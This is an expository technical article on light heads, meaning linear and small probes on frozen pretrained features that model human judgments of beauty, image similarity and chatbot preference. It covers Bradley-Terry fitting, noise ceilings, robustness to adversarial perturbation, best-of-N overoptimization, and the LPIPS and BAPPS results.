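# Light heads on frozen representations as models of human judgment

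## What a light head is and what it is asked to predict

A light head is a small function trained to predict a human judgment from the features of a large pretrained neural network, which is left unchanged. The features are a list of numbers that the network computes from an image, a text or a sound, and the head turns them into a score. Researchers fit light heads to ratings of beauty, judgments of how alike two pictures are, and people's choices between two chatbot replies. The heads are a cheap substitute for asking people. Researchers can also use them to test what information the features contain. If a very simple head predicts a judgment well, then most of what the judgment depends on was already in the features, in a form that is easy to extract.

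Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built a typical one at OpenAI. They had a new image generator and wanted an automatic estimate of how attractive its pictures would look to people. They started from CLIP, a network that earlier researchers had trained to match images with their captions, and passed photographs from a dataset called AVA through it. Each AVA photograph carries a mean rating from human viewers. The version of CLIP they used outputs 768 numbers per image. Linear regression then found one weight for each number, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the mean rating:

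score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

Training on the ratings set 769 numbers and left CLIP's hundreds of millions of weights unchanged. To score a new picture, one runs it through CLIP once and uses the fitted numbers to compute a weighted sum of the output.

The large network here is called the backbone, and its features, used with the weights unchanged, are the frozen representation. Every layer of a deep network has its own features, and a language model has a separate list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers have to choose a layer and a way of pooling the lists into one. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, for instance, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) average over the tokens of a response at an intermediate layer of a model that handles both images and text. With their smallest backbone, this gives a head of 2,048 weights.

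A linear probe is a head that computes a single weighted sum, or a linear map from one list of numbers to another. It is kept linear because a large enough head could work out the judgment from almost any detailed description of the input, and its success would then be weak evidence about the backbone. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), a work on medical records, keeps its probes linear for this reason, so that any signal they recover is attributable to the frozen features. A small nonlinear head, which is a network of a few layers, relaxes the restriction a little. It can represent interactions, such as a feature that counts in favour of a landscape and against a portrait. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one with 2,048 inputs, 256 hidden units and fewer than 600,000 parameters.

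A light head can be compared with a zero-shot score and with an adapted network. A zero-shot score uses the frozen features with no head trained on human judgments. The usual example is cosine similarity, the dot product of two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an adapted network, training on the judgments also changes the backbone, either by updating all its weights or by adding small matrices to them (LoRA). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) trains both a light head and an adapted network on the same judgments. If a linear probe beats the zero-shot score, the features contained the relevant information, but the score weighted it wrongly for predicting the judgments. If an adapted network beats the probe on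 new data, the frozen features lacked some of that information, or at least didn't contain it in linear form.

### Frozen after what?

"Frozen" means only that the backbone's weights do not change while the head trains. The term does not specify how those weights were trained earlier, which causes a good deal of confusion.

In the example above, CLIP's features come from pretraining alone. In other systems, engineers train the backbone on human preferences before freezing it and fitting a linear head on top. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a linear layer on a frozen language model. The language model's weights came from a scorer that another team had trained on preference comparisons. ProbeRM, which Wang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), likewise adapts its backbone on about 95,000 preference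 pairs before the freeze. Although both are literally linear probes on frozen features, they cannot show how much a network learns about human preference from pretraining, because it may have learned this from the preference training instead. They address the narrower engineering question of whether small heads can add detail to a backbone that already ranks responses.

Chat models fall somewhere in between. Li and colleagues use the "Instruct" version of their backbone, and developers usually train such versions further on example conversations and often on preference data. A cleaner design fits the same probe to several checkpoints of one model. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does this with a pretrained checkpoint and one that has gone through preference optimization. Even with a purely pretrained backbone, the probe's success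 could come from the architecture alone, so Zhang and colleagues also test networks with random weights.

### The human data

Numerical ratings are the most direct kind of data. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of photographs on a scale from 0 to 7 for how beautiful the image is, how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling it evokes, and how strongly it arouses the viewer. The head predicts the average rating across raters. Averaging removes much of the noise but also the differences in taste between people, so the head models the group rather than any individual.

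In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), a person says which of two items is closer to a reference. Zhang and colleagues show people a 64 × 64 pixel patch of a photograph next to two damaged copies, one perhaps blurred and the other shifted in colour. Each choice takes about three seconds. The answer depends on what the person takes "closer" to mean. Zhang and colleagues give the example of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The question has no right answer until someone specifies whether to compare colour or shape. They use small patches, which have little recognizable content, to keep the comparison to low-level appearance.

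The odd-one-out task has no reference image. The person sees three images and picks the one least like the others, which is equivalent to choosing the most similar pair. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Both examples come from *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), which uses responses to THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object. The data have since grown to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people, according to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023). Zero-shot scoring computes the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs and takes the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that, unlike ratings, the task does not require everyone to use a numerical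 scale in the same way. However, a single choice does not show how large the difference was.

In a pairwise preference task, the head predicts which of two items is better, without a reference item to measure them against. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, compares this to a taste test with two cups. The items in that paper are two replies to the same conversation, taken from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people marked the reply they preferred.

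### From choices to scores

A choice between two items is not a score, so something has to connect them. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each item a score and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

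The right-hand expression is the logistic function of a − b. Suppose reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. A difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100, and a difference of zero gives an even split.

Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. When the scored items are replies to prompts, that constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Li and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, so scores can rank two answers to the same question but shouldn't be compared between questions.

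Training chooses the head's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. For a linear probe, the difference of scores is the weighted sum of the differences between the two feature lists. The constant b drops out, so training is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Ramesh and colleagues trained a second CLIP probe this way, on 15,000 pairwise choices between images left over from their earlier human evaluations. The odd-one-out task uses the same method with three candidates instead of two. The probability of each pair of images is the exponential of its similarity divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs.

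The model assumes that people give each item a value of its own and compare two items by the difference between their values. If preferences ran in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of values could reproduce them. A linear probe cannot detect such a circle, because a weighted sum of differences is always a difference of two weighted sums, one for each item.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach, given that people disagree in their judgments. Suppose five people judge a pair of image patches and four choose the left one. A model that predicts "left" matches four of the five judgments and scores 80%, the highest possible score for this pair.

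People predict one another less accurately than the ceiling. If a fraction p of people choose left, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person scores p² + (1 − p)² on average. For the four-to-one split this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. They plot this lower quantity as their human benchmark, and a model can pass it without superhuman insight by always predicting the majority choice.

The confusion matters for HH-RLHF, where *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* cites agreement between annotators of about 63% and treats it as roughly the limit for a probe. If 63% is how often two people from the same pool pick the same reply, the ceiling would be 63% only if people were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. If every pair were equally contentious, a model that always picked the majority's choice would reach about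 75%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth. The THINGS researchers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets, so they could estimate the ceiling directly. Their estimate was 67.22%, compared with 33% for guessing.

For averaged ratings, researchers instead split the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings, and correlate the two sets of averages. This correlation, corrected for the halves being smaller than the full group, is the reliability of the ratings. Conwell and colleagues square the correlation between prediction and ratings and divide it by the square of this reliability. A prediction that correlates at 0.6 with ratings whose reliability is 0.9 thus explains 0.36 / 0.81, or 44%, of the explainable variance. They also correlate each rater's ratings with the average of all the others, and treat the mean of these correlations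 as a "ceiling of shared taste". A model of the group can exceed this ceiling too, again because the average is steadier than any single rater's ratings.

### Three families

Perceptual metrics take two items and return a distance, which should be small when people find the items alike. The light head weights each feature's contribution to the distance, as in LPIPS, the image metric of Zhang and colleagues. The human judgments are usually two-alternative forced choices (2AFC) or odd-one-out choices.

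Embedding-based scorers take one item and return a value for it, such as how beautiful a photograph is. (An embedding is the list of numbers that a backbone outputs.) The AVA probe is one such scorer. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) trained another, an aesthetic predictor, on people's ratings of how much they liked images on a scale from 1 to 10.

A reward model scores outputs so that developers can train a system on the scores or use them to select its outputs. Probe-based reward models score a response to a particular prompt. Ordinary reward models for language often also have a small linear head on the final hidden state of a language model, but probe-based ones differ in keeping the backbone fixed while the head trains.

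### Why anyone would want one

Researchers use light heads mostly because they take little compute to train. The backbone processes each item once, its features are saved, and every experiment after that is a small regression. Sun and colleagues report that training on 10,000 examples took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor for a small nonlinear head, and 4,755 seconds on a graphics card for a two-billion-parameter language model with LoRA. Light heads should also need fewer labels because they have fewer weights. Schuhmann's first model was trained on 5,000 rated images, very few by the standards of the field.

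Training is also repeatable. Li and colleagues note that with frozen features, a linear head, the Bradley-Terry penalty and a fixed quadratic penalty on the weights, the problem is convex and has one solution, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. Small nonlinear heads lack that guarantee, but they take so little compute that a researcher can train one many times and measure how much the results vary.

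A light head can predict a judgment well only if the frozen features already contain information about that judgment. We therefore need to know, for each kind of judgment, how close a light head on a purely pretrained backbone comes to the noise ceiling, and whether it stays close on items unlike its training data.

An evaluation of a light head also has to show what happens when people use its score, which is a learned proxy for the human judgment it was fitted to. Ramesh and colleagues used their second probe to choose settings for their generator before paying for human evaluations, which is a mild form of optimization. Best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, is a stronger form, and training a generator on the score is stronger still. At some point, stronger optimization leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising but people's judgments of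 the outputs stop improving or get worse. An attacker can also compute an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for people to notice that alters the score. The head's robust accuracy is how well it still agrees with people under such changes, up to a stated size. High accuracy on ordinary test items doesn't guarantee that the score will stay accurate under any of these uses or attacks, because optimization tends to produce inputs unlike any that the raters judged.

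## What theory says a linear readout can learn and how it can fail

A linear probe scores an item x as r(x) = w·φ(x), the sum of the item's frozen features φ(x) weighted by w. We omit the constant b because it cancels when two items' scores are compared. Several of the probe's limits follow from this formula in a few lines of algebra. Others come from φ, which is a complicated function of x.

### One score per item

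A probe trained on feature differences, φ(A) − φ(B), still scores each item separately and outputs the difference, r(A) − r(B), though it seems to compare the items directly. In the first version of the paper on HH-RLHF, Kirin concluded that a language model stores preference as a comparison between replies, because a probe trained on differences did far better than one trained on single replies. Kirin withdrew this evidence in the corrected version, since both probes rank pairs with the same family of functions. When both ranked the same held-out pairs, they scored 61.5% and 60.8%.

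A head that gives each item a single score r cannot reproduce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and at least one of the three predictions must be wrong. This is true however good the features are, and whether the head is linear or nonlinear.

How much this limitation matters depends on how often preferences form a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites several experiments on human choice that report such cycles, and others that dispute how common they are. According to a review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), cycles can arise systematically when items have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. Light heads usually fit pooled judgments, and pooling can also create a cycle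 that no individual has. If three raters rank three replies as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A head that takes both items at once can represent cyclic preferences. The General Preference Model gives each reply a short list of numbers instead of a single score, then combines the two lists into a result that changes sign when the replies swap places. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this property skew-symmetry. With two numbers per reply, one such rule is s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If the lists are three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each reply beats the next one around the circle by 0.87. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports that the model captured cyclic preferences in comparison data constructed to contain them, which leaves open how much it gains on ordinary data. Kirin tested that on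 HH-RLHF with two small nonlinear networks. The network that took both replies together reached 65.6% accuracy, and the one that scored them separately reached 64.9%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points. On that dataset, scoring replies one at a time seems to lose little accuracy.

### Why the solution is unique, and when it isn't

For each training pair, let d be the features of the chosen item minus those of the rejected one, and let w be the readout's weights. The loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(−w·d)). This loss curves upward as a function of w·d, which is linear in w, so the average loss over all pairs curves upward or is flat in every direction. The training problem is therefore convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum.

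Convexity alone does not guarantee a single solution. With 500 pairs and 2,048 features, the 500 differences span at most 500 dimensions, so w can change in at least 1,548 other dimensions without affecting any training prediction. New pairs may well differ in those dimensions, so their predicted outcomes would be arbitrary.

If the 500 differences are linearly independent and the probe has more than 500 weights, some w satisfies w·d = 1 for every difference d. That probe has 100% training accuracy, even if coin flips decided which item in each pair counted as chosen. Scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow for as long as training continues.

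Adding a penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, solves both problems. The penalized loss curves upward in every direction and has exactly one minimum, as Li and colleagues prove. At that minimum, the weights are finite and w has no component in the dimensions that the training pairs do not cover. Researchers choose λ by checking accuracy on held-out pairs, because training accuracy does not show which value will work best on new pairs.

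The proof assumes gradient descent on a fixed penalty. Li and colleagues trained their own heads with AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, and they show that where training stops depends on this rescaling. In an example with a single weight, the weight ends at 0.40 with a scale factor of 1 and at 1.04 with a factor of 4. Two heads trained with AdamW can therefore differ even though the problem is convex. In their experiments, however, the optimizer settings hardly affected benchmark accuracy.

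### The training pairs set the direction

The same loss shows where the direction of w comes from. For a pair with feature difference d, let p = 1 / (1 + exp(w·d)). This is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the wrong choice. The derivative of that pair's loss with respect to w is −p·d, and the derivative of the penalty is λw. At the minimum the two must cancel on average, so

w = (1/λ) × the average of p·d over the training pairs

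Li and colleagues prove a slightly more general version. The probe's weights, w, point along a weighted average of the feature differences in the training pairs, and the pairs that the probe still gets wrong, or barely gets right, count most. We can't compute w directly from this average, because how much each pair counts depends on w. But the result shows that the learned reward depends on which comparisons are chosen for training.

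This example uses two features, accuracy and length. In one dataset, each rejected reply is a copy of the chosen reply with a fact changed, so d = (1, 0). In a second, the accurate reply is also much longer, so d = (1, 2). A third has equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Solving the equation numerically with λ = 0.1 gives the following heads. The last two columns show the accurate reply's lead over an inaccurate one.

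| Training pairs | Weights (accuracy, length) | Lead if the accurate reply is longer, d = (1, 1) | Lead if it is shorter, d = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1, 0) | (1.63, 0) | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| All (1, 2) | (0.56, 1.13) | 1.69 | −0.56 |
| Half of each | (1.35, 0.65) | 2.01 | 0.70 |

All three heads pick the accurate reply when it is also the longer one, so they would score the same on a benchmark made of such pairs. When the accurate reply is shorter, the heads disagree, and the second picks the wrong one. Li and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained two heads on different subsets of the same edited captions. The two heads scored nearly the same on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

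In the mixed dataset the plain average of the differences is (1, 1), but the fitted weight on accuracy is about twice the other weight. The (1, 2) pairs are easier to get right, so their p falls to 0.07, while p for the (1, 0) pairs stays at 0.21.

Length-matched pairs have a length difference of zero, so they have no effect on a probe's length weight and don't teach it to disregard length. The remaining pairs determine that weight, and it would take pairs in which the shorter reply won to lower it. Li and colleagues make this point about their own method, whose loss also compares each real caption with the edited captions of other images, which reintroduces length differences.

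### Small changes to many pixels

Suppose someone may change every pixel value of an image by at most ε and wants to raise the score as much as possible. Let gᵢ be the gradient for pixel value i, which is the rate at which the score changes with that value. For small changes δᵢ, the score moves by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ. The best choice is to change each value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, which gives

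largest change in score ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … )

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Suppose the gradients average 0.001 in absolute value, so that changing one value from 0 to 1 would typically move the score by only 0.001. If ε is 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the score can shift by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, which is about 2.4. In the Bradley-Terry model, this shift turns an even split into a predicted 91% preference.

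Random noise of the same size barely changes the head's output. If all the gradients are equal in size and each pixel value changes by +ε or −ε at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.006. This is 388 times smaller than the worst-case shift, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixel values. A head can therefore pass every test with ordinary image noise and still be easy to attack.

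One might hope that a linear head would be safer than a large scoring network because it is so simple. But it is linear only in the features. The gradient with respect to a pixel is

gᵢ = w₁ × ∂φ₁/∂xᵢ + w₂ × ∂φ₂/∂xᵢ + …

and the derivatives of φ pass through every layer of the backbone. They differ from one image to the next, and training the head does not change them. Making the weights smaller does not help either, because halving w halves the gaps between images along with the gradients, and a ranking is as easy to overturn as before. The head can reduce its sensitivity only by moving weight to features that small pixel changes barely affect, provided that those features also predict the judgment.

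The formula would be exact if the score were linear in the pixels. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image does, so the true maximum may be smaller or larger than 2.4. A guaranteed limit would require finding the largest sum of gradients anywhere within ε of the image, which is hard to compute for a large backbone, so researchers usually run attacks and measure the accuracy that remains. The calculation does not apply directly to text, where an attacker has to swap whole words or tokens.

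### Picking the best of N

A score can also mislead without an attacker, because best-of-N selects for the scorer's mistakes as well as for quality. The simplest model assumes that a random output's proxy score P and true value V, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ.

Pairwise accuracy gives an estimate of ρ. Kendall's τ is the probability that two measures order a random pair the same way minus the probability that they order it differently, in the definition that *Large Covariance Estimation through Elliptical Factor Models* (2015) uses. For Gaussian variables τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ, a relation that *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces to Greiner in 1909. The probability of agreement is (1 + τ)/2, so

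agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Kirin's linear probe agreed with people on 61.5% of pairs, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35.

The gain from selection takes one more step. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, write V = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is noise independent of P. The selection depends only on the values of P, so the average Z of the winner is still zero, and

expected true gain = ρ × expected maximum of N standard normal values

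For N = 16 the expected maximum is about 1.77, so Kirin's probe gains about 0.6 standard deviations. Its selected reply would beat a randomly drawn one about two times in three. A perfect scorer would gain the full 1.77, and its pick would win 16 times in 17. With only two replies, a perfect scorer gains 0.56, and the probe needs about 11 replies to match that. Adding more replies raises the gain slowly, because the expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of log N. At N = 1,000 the probe's gain is only about 1.15.

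These figures treat every rater's choice as correct, which makes ρ too low. Suppose a rater picks the truly better reply with probability q, and raters' mistakes are independent of the probe's. If the probe is right with probability a, it agrees with raters with probability qa + (1 − q)(1 − a). This is closer to 50% than a is, because some of the disagreements are the raters' mistakes. If all pairs are equally contentious, the 63% agreement between HH-RLHF raters implies that q is about 0.755. Then a is about 0.73, ρ is about 0.65, and the gain at N = 16 rises from 0.6 to about 1.15. This correction is rough and covers only random mistakes. If raters as a group favour confident or flattering replies, the probe learns the same bias, and its correlation with actual quality may be lower than either estimate of ρ.

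Reddy M and Karmakar found that, outside the Gaussian model, the ordinary correlation ρ can badly overestimate or underestimate the fraction of a perfect scorer's value that a scorer achieves. In a program-writing task, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of that value at N = 4,096. Language models acting as judges had a correlation of about 0.12 and achieved 0.74 at N = 32. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so they replaced ρ with a version computed from ranks, which reduced the median error for the judges to about 4%. Pairwise agreement also depends only on order, so the estimate of 0.35 is already rank-based.

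### When more selection makes things worse

In the Gaussian model, the expected true value keeps rising with N whenever ρ is positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, saw true reward rise and then fall as they optimized against learned reward models, and concluded that simple Gaussian noise could not fully explain this.

The result can still hold when the error depends on the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if the two are jointly Gaussian and the true value varies more than the error, the true value still grows without limit under selection. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

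The errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a Gaussian. An enormous score is then most likely due to a single enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when such errors are independent of the true value, and their tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, extreme selection returns the average true value to its level before selection. The outcome is worse if the large errors fall on bad outputs, and Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of this kind in which selection drives the true value to its minimum. With power-law errors, the proxy can even become negatively correlated with the goal, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).

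Heavy tails aren't necessary, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is a standard normal variable, the score is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from average, and for the rest it carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality. Keeping the top third of outputs by score gives an average true value of about 0.74. Keeping the top 3% gives about 0.31, because most of the highest scores now belong to mediocre outputs that got lucky. (The paper gives the limit under ever stricter selection as 0. It is in fact 1, since extreme scores favour the upper edge of the noisy group, but the fall along the way is real.)

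This second route looks more likely for reward models. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They therefore attribute the fall that Gao and colleagues observed to errors that depend on true value. Both models were ordinary language reward models, and a light head could behave differently.

Best-of-N makes any given output at most N times as likely as before, so it can magnify the scorer's mistakes by at most a factor of N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this to prove, without a Gaussian assumption, that the loss in win rate from these mistakes is at most about N times the pairwise error, up to a logarithmic factor. For a probe with 38.5% error the bound is vacuous, since N times the error already exceeds 1 at N = 3. At N = 16, the error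 would have to be a few percent or less for the bound to be informative. They also show that pairwise error alone can't limit the loss in expected reward, because a rare output with an extreme value hardly affects pairwise accuracy. They suggest picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the outputs, such as the top eighth, so that drawing more outputs no longer magnifies the errors.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy correlates with results after optimization, but that the correlation varies with how highly the test responses rank and can weaken when the test prompts differ from those in use. An accuracy of 61.5% averaged over ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the few best candidates for a single prompt.

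### How training the backbone can hurt

Training the backbone as well as the head is the obvious way to address the limits that come from frozen features. Researchers already knew by 2022 that this usually improves accuracy on data like the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can reduce accuracy on data that differ.

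Suppose an input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. The backbone computes one feature, 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, which is the right answer multiplied by 0.71. Even if every training example has x₂ = 0, a linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 1.41 and so predicts x₁ + x₂, which is right for every input, including those where x₂ is not 0.

Full fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. The training examples contain no information about x₂, so its coefficient in the feature stays at 0.71. The coefficient of x₁ grows to 1.13, and the multiplier stops at 0.88. Since 0.88 × 1.13 is 1, the model fits the training data perfectly, but on new inputs it predicts x₁ + 0.62x₂. Training changed the feature only in the direction that the data covered, and the multiplier was fitted to the new coefficient of x₁.

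Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks with two linear layers. The adapted network has an error on the new data throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The proof assumes that the pretrained features are close to ideal, that the new inputs lie partly outside the span of the training inputs, and that the head starts far from its best value. When the features are flawed, the same theory predicts that the adapted network does better than a linear readout on data like the training data, because adapting the network can repair the features.

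Their experiments cover ten shifts in image classification, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar data, against 82.9% for linear probes, but only 59.3% on shifted data, against 66.2%. Probes did better on eight of the ten shifts, and the two exceptions were test sets that closely replicate the training data, as the theory predicts. The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of shifted ones. The theory gets better support from the remedy it suggests, which is to fit a linear probe first and then fine-tune from there, so that the head starts close to its best value. This averaged 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone.

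Later results on preference data show that a change of data does not always favour the probe. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that a frozen head matched full fine-tuning when both were trained on edited captions. With curated preference pairs, however, unfreezing the backbone gained 11 points on test pairs from a separate benchmark. The theorem also does not cover LoRA, which restricts how the backbone can change. The 2022 experiments tested object naming, for which pretrained image features are known to be good. The argument applies to judgments of beauty or helpfulness only to the extent that the features are equally good for them.

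## Judgments of how alike two images are

Two images can be alike in fine appearance, in layout and subject, or in the kind of thing they show. Researchers have collected a large dataset of human judgments for each type of similarity. Frozen features predict many of these judgments. Training a head on the features adds one or two percentage points for fine appearance and about twelve for kinds of object.

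### How LPIPS computes a distance

LPIPS, a metric Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes a distance between two small image patches. One version uses AlexNet, an early network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures.

The calculation starts by running both patches through the network and saving the output of five layers. Each output is a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers, one per channel. (A channel is a filter that responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle.) LPIPS divides each list by its length, so that a stronger overall response does not count as a difference. It subtracts one patch's list from the other's at every position, multiplies the difference in each channel by that channel's learned weight, squares the results and adds them up. Finally, it averages over the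 positions in each layer and adds the averages of the five layers:

d(x, x₀) = sum over layers of the average over positions of Σ (w_c × (y_c − y₀_c))²

Here c runs over the channels, and y and y₀ are the normalized lists for the two patches.

Suppose a layer has two channels and the reference patch gives (3, 4) at some position, which normalization turns into (0.6, 0.8). A copy that gives (6, 8) normalizes to the same values, so its distance from the reference is 0. If another copy gives (4, 3), it becomes (0.8, 0.6), and with both weights at 1 the squared differences add up to 0.08. Setting the second channel's weight to 0 reduces the sum to 0.04.

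With every weight at 1, LPIPS is proportional to the cosine distance between the two sets of features, so it is a zero-shot score. The light head consists of these weights, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG, a larger classifier. Training resets any negative weight to zero after each step, because a bigger difference in some feature should never make two patches count as more alike. About half of AlexNet's weights ended at zero, including 80% in the first layer and 28% in the last, so the head relies mostly on the more complex patterns that later layers detect.

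The training data are choices between two damaged copies, so training has to turn two distances into a predicted choice. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, that takes both distances and outputs the probability that a person picks the second copy. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, with a target of 0.5 if the two judges of a pair disagreed. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the gap between the distances, the small network can treat the same gap differently when both copies are near the reference and when both are far from it. Training with the small network worked better than using a loss that enforced the same margin for every pair. After training, the small network is no longer needed, and the metric's choice is the copy at the smaller distance.

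### The BAPPS dataset and its scores

The choices come from a dataset called BAPPS, which contains about 484,000 judgments by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The training part has 151,400 patches, each with two damaged copies and two judgments. Some of the damage is ordinary, such as blur, noise, compression, colour changes and small shifts or warps, alone or in combination. The rest comes from 96 small neural networks that Zhang and colleagues trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise, to get the artefacts that such networks leave behind.

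The test patches come from other photographs and have five judgments each. Two test sets use the same kinds of damage as the training data. The other four contain the output of real programs that enlarge images, sharpen video, add colour to black-and-white pictures or generate in-between video frames. These four are the better test, since people would use the metric to judge such programs and the head was not trained on their output.

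The table gives the percentage of judgments that each method matched. Guessing would match 50%. The last row gives the average of the noise ceilings that Severo, Theis and Ballé calculated for the six test sets in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*.

| Method | Artificial damage (2 sets) | Real programs (4 sets) | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference (L2) | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
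| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Frozen AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned weights) | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| One person predicting another | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Always picking the majority choice | 87.2 | 76.6 | 80.1 |

SSIM, a widely used formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, does no better here than subtracting pixels. Pixel difference covers 44% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling, frozen AlexNet 63% and LPIPS 66%. Nearly all the improvement over pixels therefore comes from the pretrained features, and the 300,000 training judgments add very little. On the real programs, the learned weights added 0.3 points for AlexNet, 1.1 for SqueezeNet (a much smaller classifier) and 1.5 for VGG. Tuning the whole network did better on the artificial damage but worse on the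 real programs.

The backbone's training seems to matter more than its architecture, because networks with random weights barely beat pixel comparisons. The kind of training matters less. A network trained without labels to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs scored 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that perceptual similarity emerges in any network that learns to predict important structure in the world.

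Raters may have consciously chosen what to pay attention to, and another group might have chosen differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which people saw a patch and a damaged copy for one second each and said whether they were the same. Across the metrics, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.93. The results may also depend on the types of damage tested. BAPPS includes many shifts and warps, which SSIM's designers did not have in mind. On an older dataset, TID2013, frozen AlexNet came close to the best traditional metric but did not beat it. The advantage of deep features over hand-written formulas is probably smaller for damage that leaves everything in place.

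### Nearly the same score without a pretrained network

Severo and colleagues built a metric called LASI that uses no pretrained network and no human judgments. It adapts a method from image compression. LASI reads each image from the top left. At each pixel, it finds the 12 weights that best predict the pixels seen so far, where each prediction is a weighted sum of 12 nearby values that come earlier in the image. Closer pixels count more in the fit. The 12 weights describe the texture around that pixel. To compare two images, LASI computes the distance between their weights at each pixel and averages it over all pixels.

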